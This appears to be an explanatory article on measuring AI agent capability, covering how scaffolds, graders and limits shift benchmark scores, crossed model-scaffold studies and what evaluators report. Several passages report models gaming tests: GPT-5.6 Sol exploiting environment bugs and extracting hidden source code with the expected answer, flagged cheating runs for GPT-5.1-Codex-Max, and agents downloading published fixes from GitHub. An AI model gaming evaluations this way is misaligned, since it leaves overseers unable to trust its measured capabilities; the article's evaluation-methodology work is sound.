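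The maintainers checked Opus 4.5's answers on eight affected tasks, including some with ambiguous descriptions, and marked all eight correct. They removed a ninth task because the paper's dataset was no longer online. One of these nine must already have counted as a pass, since the number of passes rose by only seven.

These faults had mattered less when the maintainers built the benchmark, because the best agents scored about 20%. Stronger agents reached the difficult tasks and sometimes solved them by a correct method the maintainers hadn't expected. Such faults therefore lower the best agents' scores most. If the grader wrongly rejects every answer on eight of 44 tasks, even a perfect agent scores only 82%.

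The split of 36 points for the scaffold and 17 for the grading depends on the order in which the changes were made. The maintainers describe correcting only the Claude Code runs. If none of CORE-Agent's failures came from the grading faults, its corrected score would be about 43%. If all eight affected tasks were among its failures and its answers were right, it would be 61%. With corrected grading, Claude Code's advantage over CORE-Agent could be from 34 to 52 points. Regrading CORE-Agent's saved answers would give the actual gap without any new runs.

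The two changes also mean different things. Regrading corrected the result of an agent that had already done the work. Changing the scaffold produced a different agent, and the effect varied greatly between models, as these scores from before the regrading show:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
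| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The maintainers didn't know why Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Neither would be a bug that an evaluator could patch in individual runs. Apart from the grading faults, the 42% correctly describes how Opus 4.5 performed in CORE-Agent, but it was a poor estimate of what the model could do.

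Because of the regrading, the 95% also can't be compared fairly with the other scores in the table. Sonnet 4.5's 62% might rise too if someone checked its rejected answers by hand. Until then, the fair comparison between the two models in Claude Code is 78% to 62%.

### When time runs out

All these remedies take time, and an evaluator testing an unreleased model may have only days. METR now fixes spurious failures on a small development set before the main test, then launches six runs per task. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day, but infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people have to review the suspicious runs before changing any scores. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

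METR had less time than that in September 2024, when it tested o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR received an early version on 26 August and the final one on 3 September, and finished testing on 9 September. With a basic scaffold, the model struggled to use tools. A little work on the scaffold improved the results substantially, but many potentially fixable failures remained. METR reported that the model performed no better than the best public model, and that METR couldn't confidently set an upper limit on its capabilities.

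The same problem came up three months later with o1 itself. The December edition, OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), reports that an early version of o1 did worse than a public model in METR's basic scaffold. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having it choose among six options at each step. After that, the agent performed about as well as people given two hours per task. Even so, METR estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. OpenAI hadn't told METR which tool formats it had used in training.

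METR could have counted those failures as successes under its guidelines, but with a share that large, the score depends heavily on how they are handled. If 70% of the 60 failures in the 100-run example were spurious, leaving those 42 runs as failures would give a success rate of 40%, excluding them 69%, and counting them as successes 82%. METR instead published the measured performance and said it was not a good upper limit. In the same document, OpenAI rated o1 as low risk for autonomy, while describing its risk evaluations as a lower bound on what the model might do.

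If nobody can repair the scaffold in time, the evaluator can draw a random sample of the spoiled runs and have a person check each step and patch the faults by hand. Suppose 7 of 14 patched runs pass. Applying that rate to all 42 spoiled runs gives an estimated overall pass rate of 61%, and the small sample adds a standard error of about 5.6 points. This is still imprecise, but much more useful than a range from 40% to 82%.

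More recently, evaluators have relied on other evidence when the main score was uncertain. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. It compared this estimate with results on tasks scored by people, other benchmarks and its own impressions of the model, and found that they broadly agreed.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, the difficulty was undeserved passes. OpenAI gave METR more help than it had with o1, including the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold. But METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its simple scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

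As Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports, the result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

Excluding the runs made the estimate so uncertain because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks, of which METR had few. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's standard rule prevented it from choosing the most convenient of the three estimates after seeing them, but METR considered none of them a robust measurement. METR still concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software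 and research work.

Removing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would have shown more directly what the model could do without cheating, though it might have found other loopholes. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. The scaffold may have partly caused the cheating in some of these runs, and a change to the prompt would be easy to test before the next full set of runs.

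## Comparing models across several scaffolds

An evaluator who suspects that a prompt is causing failures can change it and rerun the tasks. A crossed design extends this idea to whole scaffolds by running every model in every scaffold, on the same tasks and with the same limits. The evaluator can then split the scores into the effect of the model, the effect of the scaffold, and a remainder specific to particular model-scaffold pairs. Nobody has to check individual steps or decide which runs the software spoiled.

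### Splitting four scores

Zhang and colleagues used this design in *When Agents Fail*. The four scores below come from 45 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified that annotators expected to take an experienced developer at least an hour. Each model-scaffold pair attempted every task four times.

| | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.1% | 32.2% | 34.2% |
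| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% | 46.7% |
| Scaffold average | 33.3% | 47.5% | 40.4% |

MiniMax's average is 6.3 points above the overall average, and Codex CLI's is 7.1 points below it. If the two effects simply added up, MiniMax in Codex CLI would score 40.4 + 6.3 − 7.1, or 39.6%. It scored 30.6%, which leaves a pairing residual of −9.0 points. In general:

residual = score − model average − scaffold average + overall average

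In a two-by-two table, the four residuals always have the same size. Here they are +9.0 for DeepSeek in Codex CLI and MiniMax in OpenCode, and −9.0 for the other two pairs, so we can't tell from this table whether MiniMax does unusually well in OpenCode or unusually badly in Codex CLI. Testing more scaffolds helps answer this. MiniMax scored 52.2% in the Pi scaffold and 31.1% in DeepAgents, so neither of its scores in the table is a lone exception.

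MiniMax averaged 12.5 points higher than DeepSeek across the two scaffolds. It led by 31 points in OpenCode, but DeepSeek led by about 6 in Codex CLI. Someone who used the averages to choose a model for Codex CLI would pick the one that scored lower there.

Measuring whether a change of scaffold helps one model more than another also takes more data. The gap between two scaffolds for one model is calculated from two noisy scores, and comparing that gap between two models requires four. If the scores are independent and equally noisy, the comparison needs twice as many runs per model-scaffold pair to be as precise as the measurement of a single gap.

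### Valid completion rates

The full study by Zhang and colleagues covers 111 settings and 52,168 runs. The main part tests four models with each of four general-purpose scaffolds on six benchmarks, with four runs per task. Two of the benchmarks require image input, which DeepSeek does not support, so averages across all six use only the other three models. The remaining settings are a stress test and two reference systems, each pairing a company's model with the same company's scaffold.

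Besides scores, the researchers report the valid completion rate, which is the share of all scheduled runs that end normally and produce something to grade. The rates below are from LOCA-Bench, where an agent works through a very long context and must leave a set of applications in an exact final state.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
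| Qwen3.6-35B | 76% | 100% | 80% | 99% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32% | 97% | 40% | 98% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 16% | 60% | 48% | 98% |

Kimi completed only 16.3% of its runs in DeepAgents, and that result alone doesn't show why. The other results in the table rule out the simplest explanations. DeepAgents works on this benchmark, because DeepSeek completed 95% of its runs there, and Kimi can complete the tasks' long loops, because it did so 98% of the time in Codex CLI. Kimi's average across scaffolds is 55.6%, DeepAgents' average across models is 55.0%, and the overall average is 77.3%. Adding the model and scaffold effects predicts a rate of 33.3% for the pair, so the residual is −17.0 points.

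Residuals calculated from percentages can be misleading near 100%. For DeepSeek in Codex CLI, adding the effects predicts a valid completion rate of 119%, which is impossible. Almost every run finished properly (98.7%), but the residual is −20.5, which looks worse than Kimi's in DeepAgents. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), avoid this problem because they have no upper limit.

A residual also depends on what else is in the comparison. On the 45 programming tasks, Kimi's valid completion residual in DeepAgents is −13.4 points in a comparison of three models and −20.0 when DeepSeek is added, even though Kimi's runs are the same in both.

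### What valid completion reveals about blame

The valid completion rate helps show where runs fail. If many runs end abnormally, the evaluator should check time limits, tool-call parsing and error recovery. If runs end normally but leave nothing to grade, the problem is more likely in how the agent stops and submits its work. DeepAgents lost nearly ten times as many runs to abnormal endings as to bad submissions, while Codex CLI lost roughly the same number to each.

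Knowing the stage at which a run failed doesn't identify the cause. Of Kimi's 300 LOCA-Bench runs in DeepAgents, 251 had runtime errors, and 235 of those looked like timeouts. A timeout can happen because the scaffold makes too many calls, the model writes too much, or the server is slow. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek through its maker's service but hosted Kimi and MiniMax on their own machine, so some of DeepSeek's advantage in valid completion could come from faster hosting.

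A high rate can also hide a bad failure. ClawMark simulates several days of office work and gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100. Kimi had these results on it:

| Scaffold | Valid completion | Score | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 12.0 | 0.17 million |
| Pi | 99% | 11.9 | 0.06 million |
| OpenCode | 88% | 70.4 | 3.2 million |
| DeepAgents | 53% | 58.7 | 9.7 million |

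Kimi scored lowest in the two scaffolds where its runs finished most reliably. Token counts suggest that it stopped very early there and that the scaffolds accepted this as a normal ending. Kimi sometimes planned an action in its reasoning but then produced neither an action nor any visible text. The researchers found this in 41% of the Pi runs, 7% of the Codex CLI runs and none of the others. But the affected runs scored within 1.3 points of the unaffected ones in the same scaffold, so the missing actions can't explain most of the gap in scores between scaffolds, and its cause is still unknown.

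In DeepAgents, nearly a third of Kimi's score came from runs that ended abnormally after doing useful work. Excluding these runs would discard real successes, but counting them credits an agent that couldn't finish normally.

### The fit score

To combine both kinds of result, Zhang and colleagues first multiply each run's task score, S, by its valid completion indicator, U, which is 1 or 0. The average over all scheduled runs is J, the score a pair earned through valid completions. They then divide J by the best J that the same model achieved in any of the four scaffolds, and average these ratios over the benchmarks:

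Fit = 100 × average over benchmarks of (J / best J for that model)

If a model scores 30% on a benchmark in one scaffold and 60% in its best one, the ratio for that benchmark is 0.5. A scaffold's cross-model fit is the geometric mean of its fit scores, which penalises a scaffold that works badly with even one model.

| Scaffold | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K2.7 | Qwen3.6-35B | Cross-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
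| OpenCode | 86.9 | 87.1 | 88.6 | 87.5 |
| Pi | 73.7 | 76.2 | 81.7 | 77.1 |
| Codex CLI | 72.4 | 60.5 | 91.2 | 73.6 |
| DeepAgents | 60.6 | 61.3 | 71.3 | 64.2 |

Fit is useful for choosing a scaffold for a given model, but it can't be used to compare models. Qwen in Codex CLI has the highest fit score in the table but solved only 27% of the 45 programming tasks. Its fit score is high because Qwen did little better in any other scaffold.

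OpenCode stays in first place no matter which single model or benchmark the researchers leave out. The middle of the ranking is much less stable. Codex CLI overtakes Pi if they leave out Kimi, and drops below DeepAgents if they leave out LOCA-Bench, where Codex CLI was the best scaffold for every model.

Requiring valid completion can reverse a comparison between scaffolds. MiniMax solved 31.1% of the programming tasks in DeepAgents and 30.6% in Codex CLI. When only valid completions count, its score drops to 25.6% in DeepAgents and stays at 30.6% in Codex CLI.

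Changing the task setup can also change which scaffold scores higher. In AgentSkillOS, an agent has to pick suitable packaged instructions from a library and use them to produce a file. With 200 packages in the library, MiniMax scored 93.5 in OpenCode and 85.4 in Pi. With 900, most of them irrelevant, it scored 64.1 in OpenCode and 90.0 in Pi. A scaffold's advantage on one version of a benchmark may therefore not carry over to a harder version of the same tasks.

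### Studies with smaller differences

Other crossed studies have mostly found smaller effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open-source scaffolds on command-line tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran the same pairs unchanged to find out how much of the apparent scaffold effect was chance. Dan and colleagues crossed three models with three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2, and Starace did so for five models on general-assistant questions.

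| Study | Models × scaffolds | Tasks | Gap between a model's best and worst scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 642 programming | 0.9 to 7.5 points |
| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 50 command-line | 2 and 8 points |
| Liu and Han | 7 × 3 | 45 programming | 4 to 14 points |
| Starace | 5 × 3 | 139 general questions | 3 to 28 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 × 4 | 45 programming | 5 to 38 points |
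| Zhang and colleagues | 4 × 4 | 75 long-context | 28 to 74 points |

Chance alone will produce a gap between the best and worst scores, because that gap can never be negative. When Liu and Han reran the same model and scaffold on their 45 tasks, a median of 13% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. With that much variation, three identical scaffolds run once each would show an average gap of about 6 points between the highest and lowest scores. Most of the gaps in the first three rows are therefore not evidence of a real difference.

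Switching scaffolds also changed 13% of the outcomes in the median comparison, while switching models changed 26%. The researchers then looked for tasks on which one scaffold reliably did better. Among tasks where two scaffolds' outcomes differed in both of two runs, the same scaffold did better both times in 5 cases, and the better scaffold changed between runs in 7. When two models were compared in the same scaffold, the same model did better both times in 10 of 15 cases. These counts are small, but they fit the view that the model has a more consistent effect than the scaffold on these tasks.

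A significant difference between scaffolds in one run can lose its significance when runs are combined. In a first run on a larger set of 445 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In a second run, one scaffold trailed another by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant. With both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

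Vats and Golev also reported a much larger difference in token use. With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source scaffold. Some of that difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's figures come to roughly 550 to 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few for an agent that resends its instructions and history each time. Liu and Han estimated costs for the five of their seven models that have a list price, multiplying each model's token counts by its vendor's prices. The most expensive scaffold cost between 3% and 300% more than the cheapest, depending on the model and tasks.

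### Why the results differ

The studies by Liu and Han and by Zhang and colleagues are the most directly comparable, because both used the same 45 programming tasks. Unfinished runs account for much of the difference between their results. In Zhang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek validly completed at least 94% of its runs in every scaffold, and its scores varied by only 5 points across scaffolds. Kimi's scores varied by 38 points, and its valid completion rate ranged from 26% in DeepAgents to 96% in Pi.

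Valid completion doesn't explain all of Kimi's gap, however. In Codex CLI, Kimi solved 10.6% of the tasks and completed 39.4% of its runs validly, so it solved at most 27% of its valid runs. In OpenCode, the same calculation gives at least 46%. Even if Kimi had completed as many runs validly in Codex CLI as in OpenCode, it would probably still have solved fewer tasks in Codex CLI.

Output limits may explain another difference. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds that Liu and Han tested on the larger set. The model's responses sometimes exceeded the maximum length. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 34 OpenCode runs ended that way, of which 33 failed. The researchers raised the limit and reran the 73 tasks on which a response had exceeded it in any OpenCode run. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is consistent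 with the explanation but could still be chance (p = 0.076). This fits METR's description of a spurious failure, since the same fix would work on nearly any task. The researchers only looked for it because running the models across several scaffolds had shown that this pairing was unusual.

Unequal limits can also create differences that look like traits of the scaffolds themselves. In Vats and Golev's study, Goose and OpenHands stopped after 40 turns, while OpenCode had only a time limit. OpenCode therefore never failed by running out of turns and more often ran out of time. The researchers treat this as part of each scaffold's failure pattern. That is reasonable for a buyer, but it shows little about how the scaffolds would behave under equal limits.

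How much the scaffold matters also depends on the type of task. LOCA-Bench fills the context with more material than a model can easily handle, so scores depend heavily on what the scaffold keeps and drops. But on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the nine pairs solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, which left little room for any scaffold to help.

### Two kinds of variance share

Published variance shares exaggerate this contrast. On LOCA-Bench, Zhang and colleagues attribute 67.2% of the variation to the scaffold, 9.4% to the model and 23.4% to the pairing of the two. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues attribute 0.29% to the scaffold, 2.65% to the model and 0.36% to the pairing.

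The two sets of figures divide up different things. The LOCA-Bench shares describe variation among the 16 average scores. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 shares describe variation among thousands of individual passes and failures, most of which comes from differences between tasks (31.7%) and from everything else that varies from run to run (65.0%). To compare them, we can rescale the second set so that the model, scaffold and pairing add up to 100%, and calculate the same shares for the 45 programming tasks:

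| Share of variation among average scores | LOCA-Bench | 45 programming tasks | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9% | 34% | 80% |
| Scaffold | 67% | 34% | 9% |
| Pairing | 23% | 32% | 11% |

The benchmarks still differ widely, but the scaffold's share on SWE-Bench Pro V2 is now 9% rather than 0.3%. Conversely, the scaffold explains about 12% of individual passes and failures on LOCA-Bench.

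A small share of the variance can also hide a difference that matters in practice. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the model Inkling solved 91.6% of the tasks in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi, so it failed nearly twice as often in Pi. This gap barely affects the overall variance because the other two models each scored about the same in every scaffold.

The shares also depend on which models are compared. Adding a very weak model raises the share attributed to models and lowers the scaffolds' share, even if the scaffolds affect every model as before.

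### Model strength and training

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models need less help from their scaffold. Of the three models on SWE-Bench Pro V2, Inkling was the weakest and the most sensitive to the scaffold. But in Starace's study, Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points on the same harder questions. The extra structure helped the Claude models more consistently than those from other companies, which suggests that model family matters at least as much as strength. Starace also ran every model with extended reasoning turned off. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may help more in that setting than when the model can plan in its own reasoning.

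He concludes that a score from one scaffold is a "scaffold-conditional" estimate, not a property of the model. He argues that running even one other scaffold would show whether the headline score is fragile.

Another possible cause is that developers train a model in one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models' scores varied far less. Commercial models don't seem to depend this strongly on their makers' scaffolds, at least for programming. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, and 37 and 38 in the other two scaffolds. DeepSeek's model solved 21 in DeepSeek's own scaffold, about as many as in the others.

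In METR's February 2026 test, which supports the same conclusion, neither Claude Code nor Codex significantly outperformed METR's own scaffolds. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result, and Codex with Triframe, which is more elaborate. Before each step in Triframe, one copy of the model generates advice, several generate possible actions, and others rate those actions.

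The researcher checked two ways the test could have been unfair to the commercial products. Claude Code might have needed more tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. The scoring code had also rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored those runs.

Neither model ran in the other company's product, so the design wasn't crossed. The test can show whether a specialised scaffold beats a general one for its own model, but it can't separate a scaffold's average effect from its fit with that model. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and METR paired them that way, which gave its own scaffolds an advantage.

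### Whether scaffolds agree on the ranking

Most leaderboards are far from testing every model with every scaffold on every benchmark. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They mostly used a specialised scaffold for each benchmark and added a general-purpose one on three of them. When a scaffold appears on only one benchmark, nobody can tell whether its low scores come from the scaffold or from hard tasks. Coverage was still much better than before the project, when only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

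The project also showed that a scaffold can distort scores in ways that comparing models across scaffolds won't explain. One customer-service scaffold leaked data about the test to the agent. The team found the leak by searching the logs after it had paid for the runs, and removed the scaffold from its analysis.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a later version of the leaderboard with 54 models, counting each reasoning setting separately, and 13 scaffolds. They estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models for each benchmark. With enough tasks, their measure is approximately:

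agreement = V(model) / (V(model) + V(pairing))

V(model) is the variance of the differences between models that persist across scaffolds, and V(pairing) is the variance of the pairing effects. If the two are equal, agreement is 0.5. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard.

Of the two scaffolds that Kapoor and colleagues used on Online Mind2Web, one relies on screenshots and the other on browser-automation software, so a model that is bad at reading images might rank low with the first and high with the second. The agreement on CORE-Bench is high probably because the 34 models compared there differ enough in strength for most pairs to stay in the same order. Similar models can still change order, as four Claude models did on that benchmark.

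These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, and the one for CORE-Bench Hard from 0.631 to 0.947.

Adding tasks can't raise the reliability of the model ranking above V(model) / (V(model) + V(pairing)/s), where s is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, this limit is 0.67 for two scaffolds and 0.80 for four. On Online Mind2Web, an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the estimated reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. The same data are much more reliable for ranking complete products, meaning fixed pairs of model and scaffold. Reliability for these pairs was between 0.935 and 0.994 across the nine benchmarks, because the pairing effect is then part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

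Averages can also hide effects on individual tasks. If a new scaffold lets a model solve ten more tasks but makes it fail ten it used to solve, the average stays the same. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models in which tasks they help solve. This estimate seems to conflict with Liu and Han, who found no tasks on which one scaffold reliably did better than the others. But Liu and Han compared three mature coding agents on one kind of work, while the leaderboard includes scaffolds with very different tools.

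Vats and Golev give a possible example. OpenCode and OpenHands had the same overall pass rate, but OpenHands solved 69% of the tasks that required writing a program from scratch and OpenCode solved 38%. Each figure comes from only 16 attempts, so the comparison needs to be rerun before anyone relies on it.

### Faults that every scaffold shares

A crossed design can reveal a fault only if the fault affects some model-scaffold pairs more than others. Suppose a faulty grader lowers every score by 10 points. The model averages, scaffold averages and overall average all drop by 10, but the residuals and the ranking stay the same, so nothing in the table suggests a problem.

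This happened in the original SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions for 27 tasks, often because the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. Before the repair, every combination of model and scaffold they had tried failed 18 of these tasks, so the tasks would have seemed very hard from the scores alone. After the repair, all the frontier systems solved 15 tasks in this group.

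Shared faults can raise scores as well. When Liu and Han first ran their agents with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs downloaded the published fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off the agents' access to everything except the model. If they had kept the runs, the scaffolds might have appeared equally good because all of them let the model look up the answer.

The adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to the benchmark, is another common source of faults. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Zhang and colleagues built a shared adapter for all four of their scaffolds. This makes the comparison fairer, but a mistake in the shared code could lower all the scores.

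Evaluators can find some shared faults without running a model. Dan and colleagues confirmed that the reference solution passes all 642 tasks in their repaired benchmark and that an empty submission fails them all. This check catches a broken grader or a missing file, but it would miss a test that requires something the instructions leave out, because the reference solution already meets that requirement.

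## Reporting a result and reading someone else's

Most people who use an agent's score can't rerun the evaluation or search its logs. They have to judge the score from the published report, and they can't tell from a percentage alone whether the model, the scaffold or the grader limited the result.

### What to report

| Item | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning effort | Whether two scores describe the same model in the same setting |
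| Scaffold and its version | Whether two agents differ only in the model, and whether an update has made the score out of date |
| Tools and network access | Which decisions the model made, and whether it could look up the answer |
| Limits on tokens, steps, time and memory | Whether failed runs were short of resources |
| Interventions, by type and number | How many successes relied on a person |
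| Failures, by cause | How much a better scaffold might raise the score |
| Runs excluded or repeated, and the rule for choosing them | Whether the evaluator gave only the failures another try |
| Raw and corrected scores | How much the result depends on judgement calls |
| Transcripts, where possible | Whether the other entries are right |

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each and passes 49. In nine of the runs a person repaired a garbled tool call, and six of those runs passed. Scaffold crashes ended seven other runs. The evaluator repeated each of those seven once and three passed, which raised the score to a corrected 52%. If the report gives these counts along with the 52%, a buyer who will have the same scaffold and nobody to repair it can subtract the six helped passes and the three passes from repeated runs. Without repairs or repeats, the agent would have passed at least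 43 tasks, and possibly more, since some of the helped runs might have passed anyway.

Short notes can be useful too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says that its scores cover 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so leaving out the other 16 can't have changed a score by more than about 3 points. It also notes a major scaffold upgrade in February 2026, so readers know not to compare scores from before and after that date.

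### The case for disclosing the scaffold

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper from May 2026, argues that scores on long tasks can't support comparisons between models unless the scaffold is public. People read the same score as a property of the model, the benchmark or the agent. These readings conflict, and the researchers conclude that only the last is well defined. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in one scaffold and 55.4% in another. The scores can't both measure the model alone, because it would then have two different levels of ability, and the rise can't measure progress in models, because the model didn't change. Both scores can be true of agents, since Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds makes two agents.

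For comparing models, they accept either one specified scaffold for every model or a crossed design. Either way, they want each submission to include a "Harness Card" that describes the run's limits and the scaffold's tools, context management, retry and stopping rules, logging, output checks and permissions. Their example card specifies 50 steps, 120 seconds per step and a context of 32,000 tokens, among other settings.

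The card describes only the setup. It has a field for points where a person must approve an action, but none for how often anyone intervened, why runs failed, or which runs the evaluators excluded. An evaluator would have to report those separately.

The paper also makes the stronger claim that, among similar models, the scaffold often matters more than the model. In its test of three models in three scaffolds, two models changed order in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Six is the most possible in this design, but three of the reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one run in 200. The researchers had also chosen models with similar scores and built scaffolds that ranged from minimal to elaborate, which made a large scaffold effect likely. Disclosure is worthwhile even if the stronger claim is wrong. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the model mattered more than the scaffold, but Inkling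 still failed nearly twice as often in one scaffold as in another.

The researchers answer several objections, such as the view that better models will make scaffolds unimportant, but they say little about trade secrets, cost or leaked test answers.

A company that regards its prompts and context management as a competitive advantage can still publish its limits, tools, retry rules and version number. An outside evaluator can inspect the rest in confidence, as METR did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve that report. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and it didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

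Writing down a configuration costs almost nothing. Testing several scaffolds costs more, although the paper's 1,800 runs cost only $215.79, or 12 cents each. At $282 per run, the average for the best model in TasteVal, the same number of runs would cost over $500,000. It seems reasonable to expect everyone to report their configuration, but to expect tests on a second scaffold only when runs are cheap or the decision is important.

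The risk of leaking answers is a better reason to withhold some transcripts. The transcript of a successful run contains a solution, and a later model might train on it or find it online. The risk depends on the tasks. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's 731 public tasks come from open-source projects, so their fixes are already public. Another 276 tasks come from startups' private code, and Scale has held back 858 more for future analysis. Publishing transcripts of those tasks would defeat the purpose of keeping them private. Instead, an outside reviewer could read the transcripts, and the evaluator could publish the reviewer's counts of failures by cause.

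Disclosure also doesn't stop a developer from trying ten scaffolds and reporting only the best score. The paper leaves this problem open. If developers stated how many scaffolds they tried, readers could at least allow for the selection.

### METR's declaration and its later reports

A list of settings can't show what the evaluators failed to try, so METR asks them in its guidelines to finish with an attestation. They attest that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover what the model could do with more elicitation, scale or time. METR also suggests having another team try to beat the score, and later comparing the projection with what agents can actually do.

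Evaluators could honestly make the declaration about easy improvements and still be wrong because the developer hadn't told them about a useful technique. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max addresses this by including statements from OpenAI. OpenAI asserted that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, that it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. METR published a summary of these statements and noted that it hadn't verified them. It still had much more information than it did for o1, when it didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training.

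The report describes METR's elicitation in detail. Each attempt had a budget of 32 million tokens, the largest METR had used, but going beyond 5 million helped only a little. METR also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple scaffold that summarises old messages. Both seemed to do worse than its usual scaffold, though METR couldn't run them on exactly the same tasks.

Readers can also see how much METR's judgement calls affected the time horizon:

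| Treatment | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result, with cheating runs as failures | 2 h 42 min |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating runs counted as successes | About 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | About 5 h 15 min |

A language model flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and people confirmed 14. METR found the faulty tasks by reading only failed runs, and it warned that this made the correction highly biased. According to a dated log, OpenAI told METR on 12 November 2025 that a bug might have affected the model and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft of the report only two days later.

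The report also contains a projection that others can now check. METR's worst-case estimate for April 2026 was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it measured 11.3 hours under its standard rule and 71 hours when it excluded the cheating runs. Whether the projection held up therefore depends on how one treats the cheating, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks in between.

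### Two scores for Claude Opus 4.5

The 45.9% and 55.4% reported for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro may not be a clean comparison of two scaffolds, because the origin of the higher score is unclear. The lower score comes from Scale Labs, which used an open-source scaffold called SWE-agent. A chart by Quesma (2026) lists the higher one for Claude Code as self-reported. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a leaderboard page by Morph, a company that sells a code-search tool for agents. The November 2026 version of that page no longer includes the score. Morph's companion page on Claude models gives 55.4% as the starting score of a newer model, Opus 4.6, in the company's own tests. This could be a coincidence, or someone may have attached the number to the wrong model.

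Checking the pair against the list leaves many gaps:

| Item | 45.9% | 55.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | SWE-agent, no version given | Claude Code, no version given |
| Limits | 250 turns, no cost limit | Not stated |
| Margin of error | ±3.6 points | Not stated |
| Excluded runs | None stated | Not stated |
| Failures by cause | Not stated for this model | Not stated |
| Corrections | None stated | Not stated |

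The unrounded score of 45.89% doesn't correspond to a whole number of passes out of 731. It matches 335 out of 730, so one task may be missing. That would hardly affect the result, but a count of excluded runs would show whether it happened.

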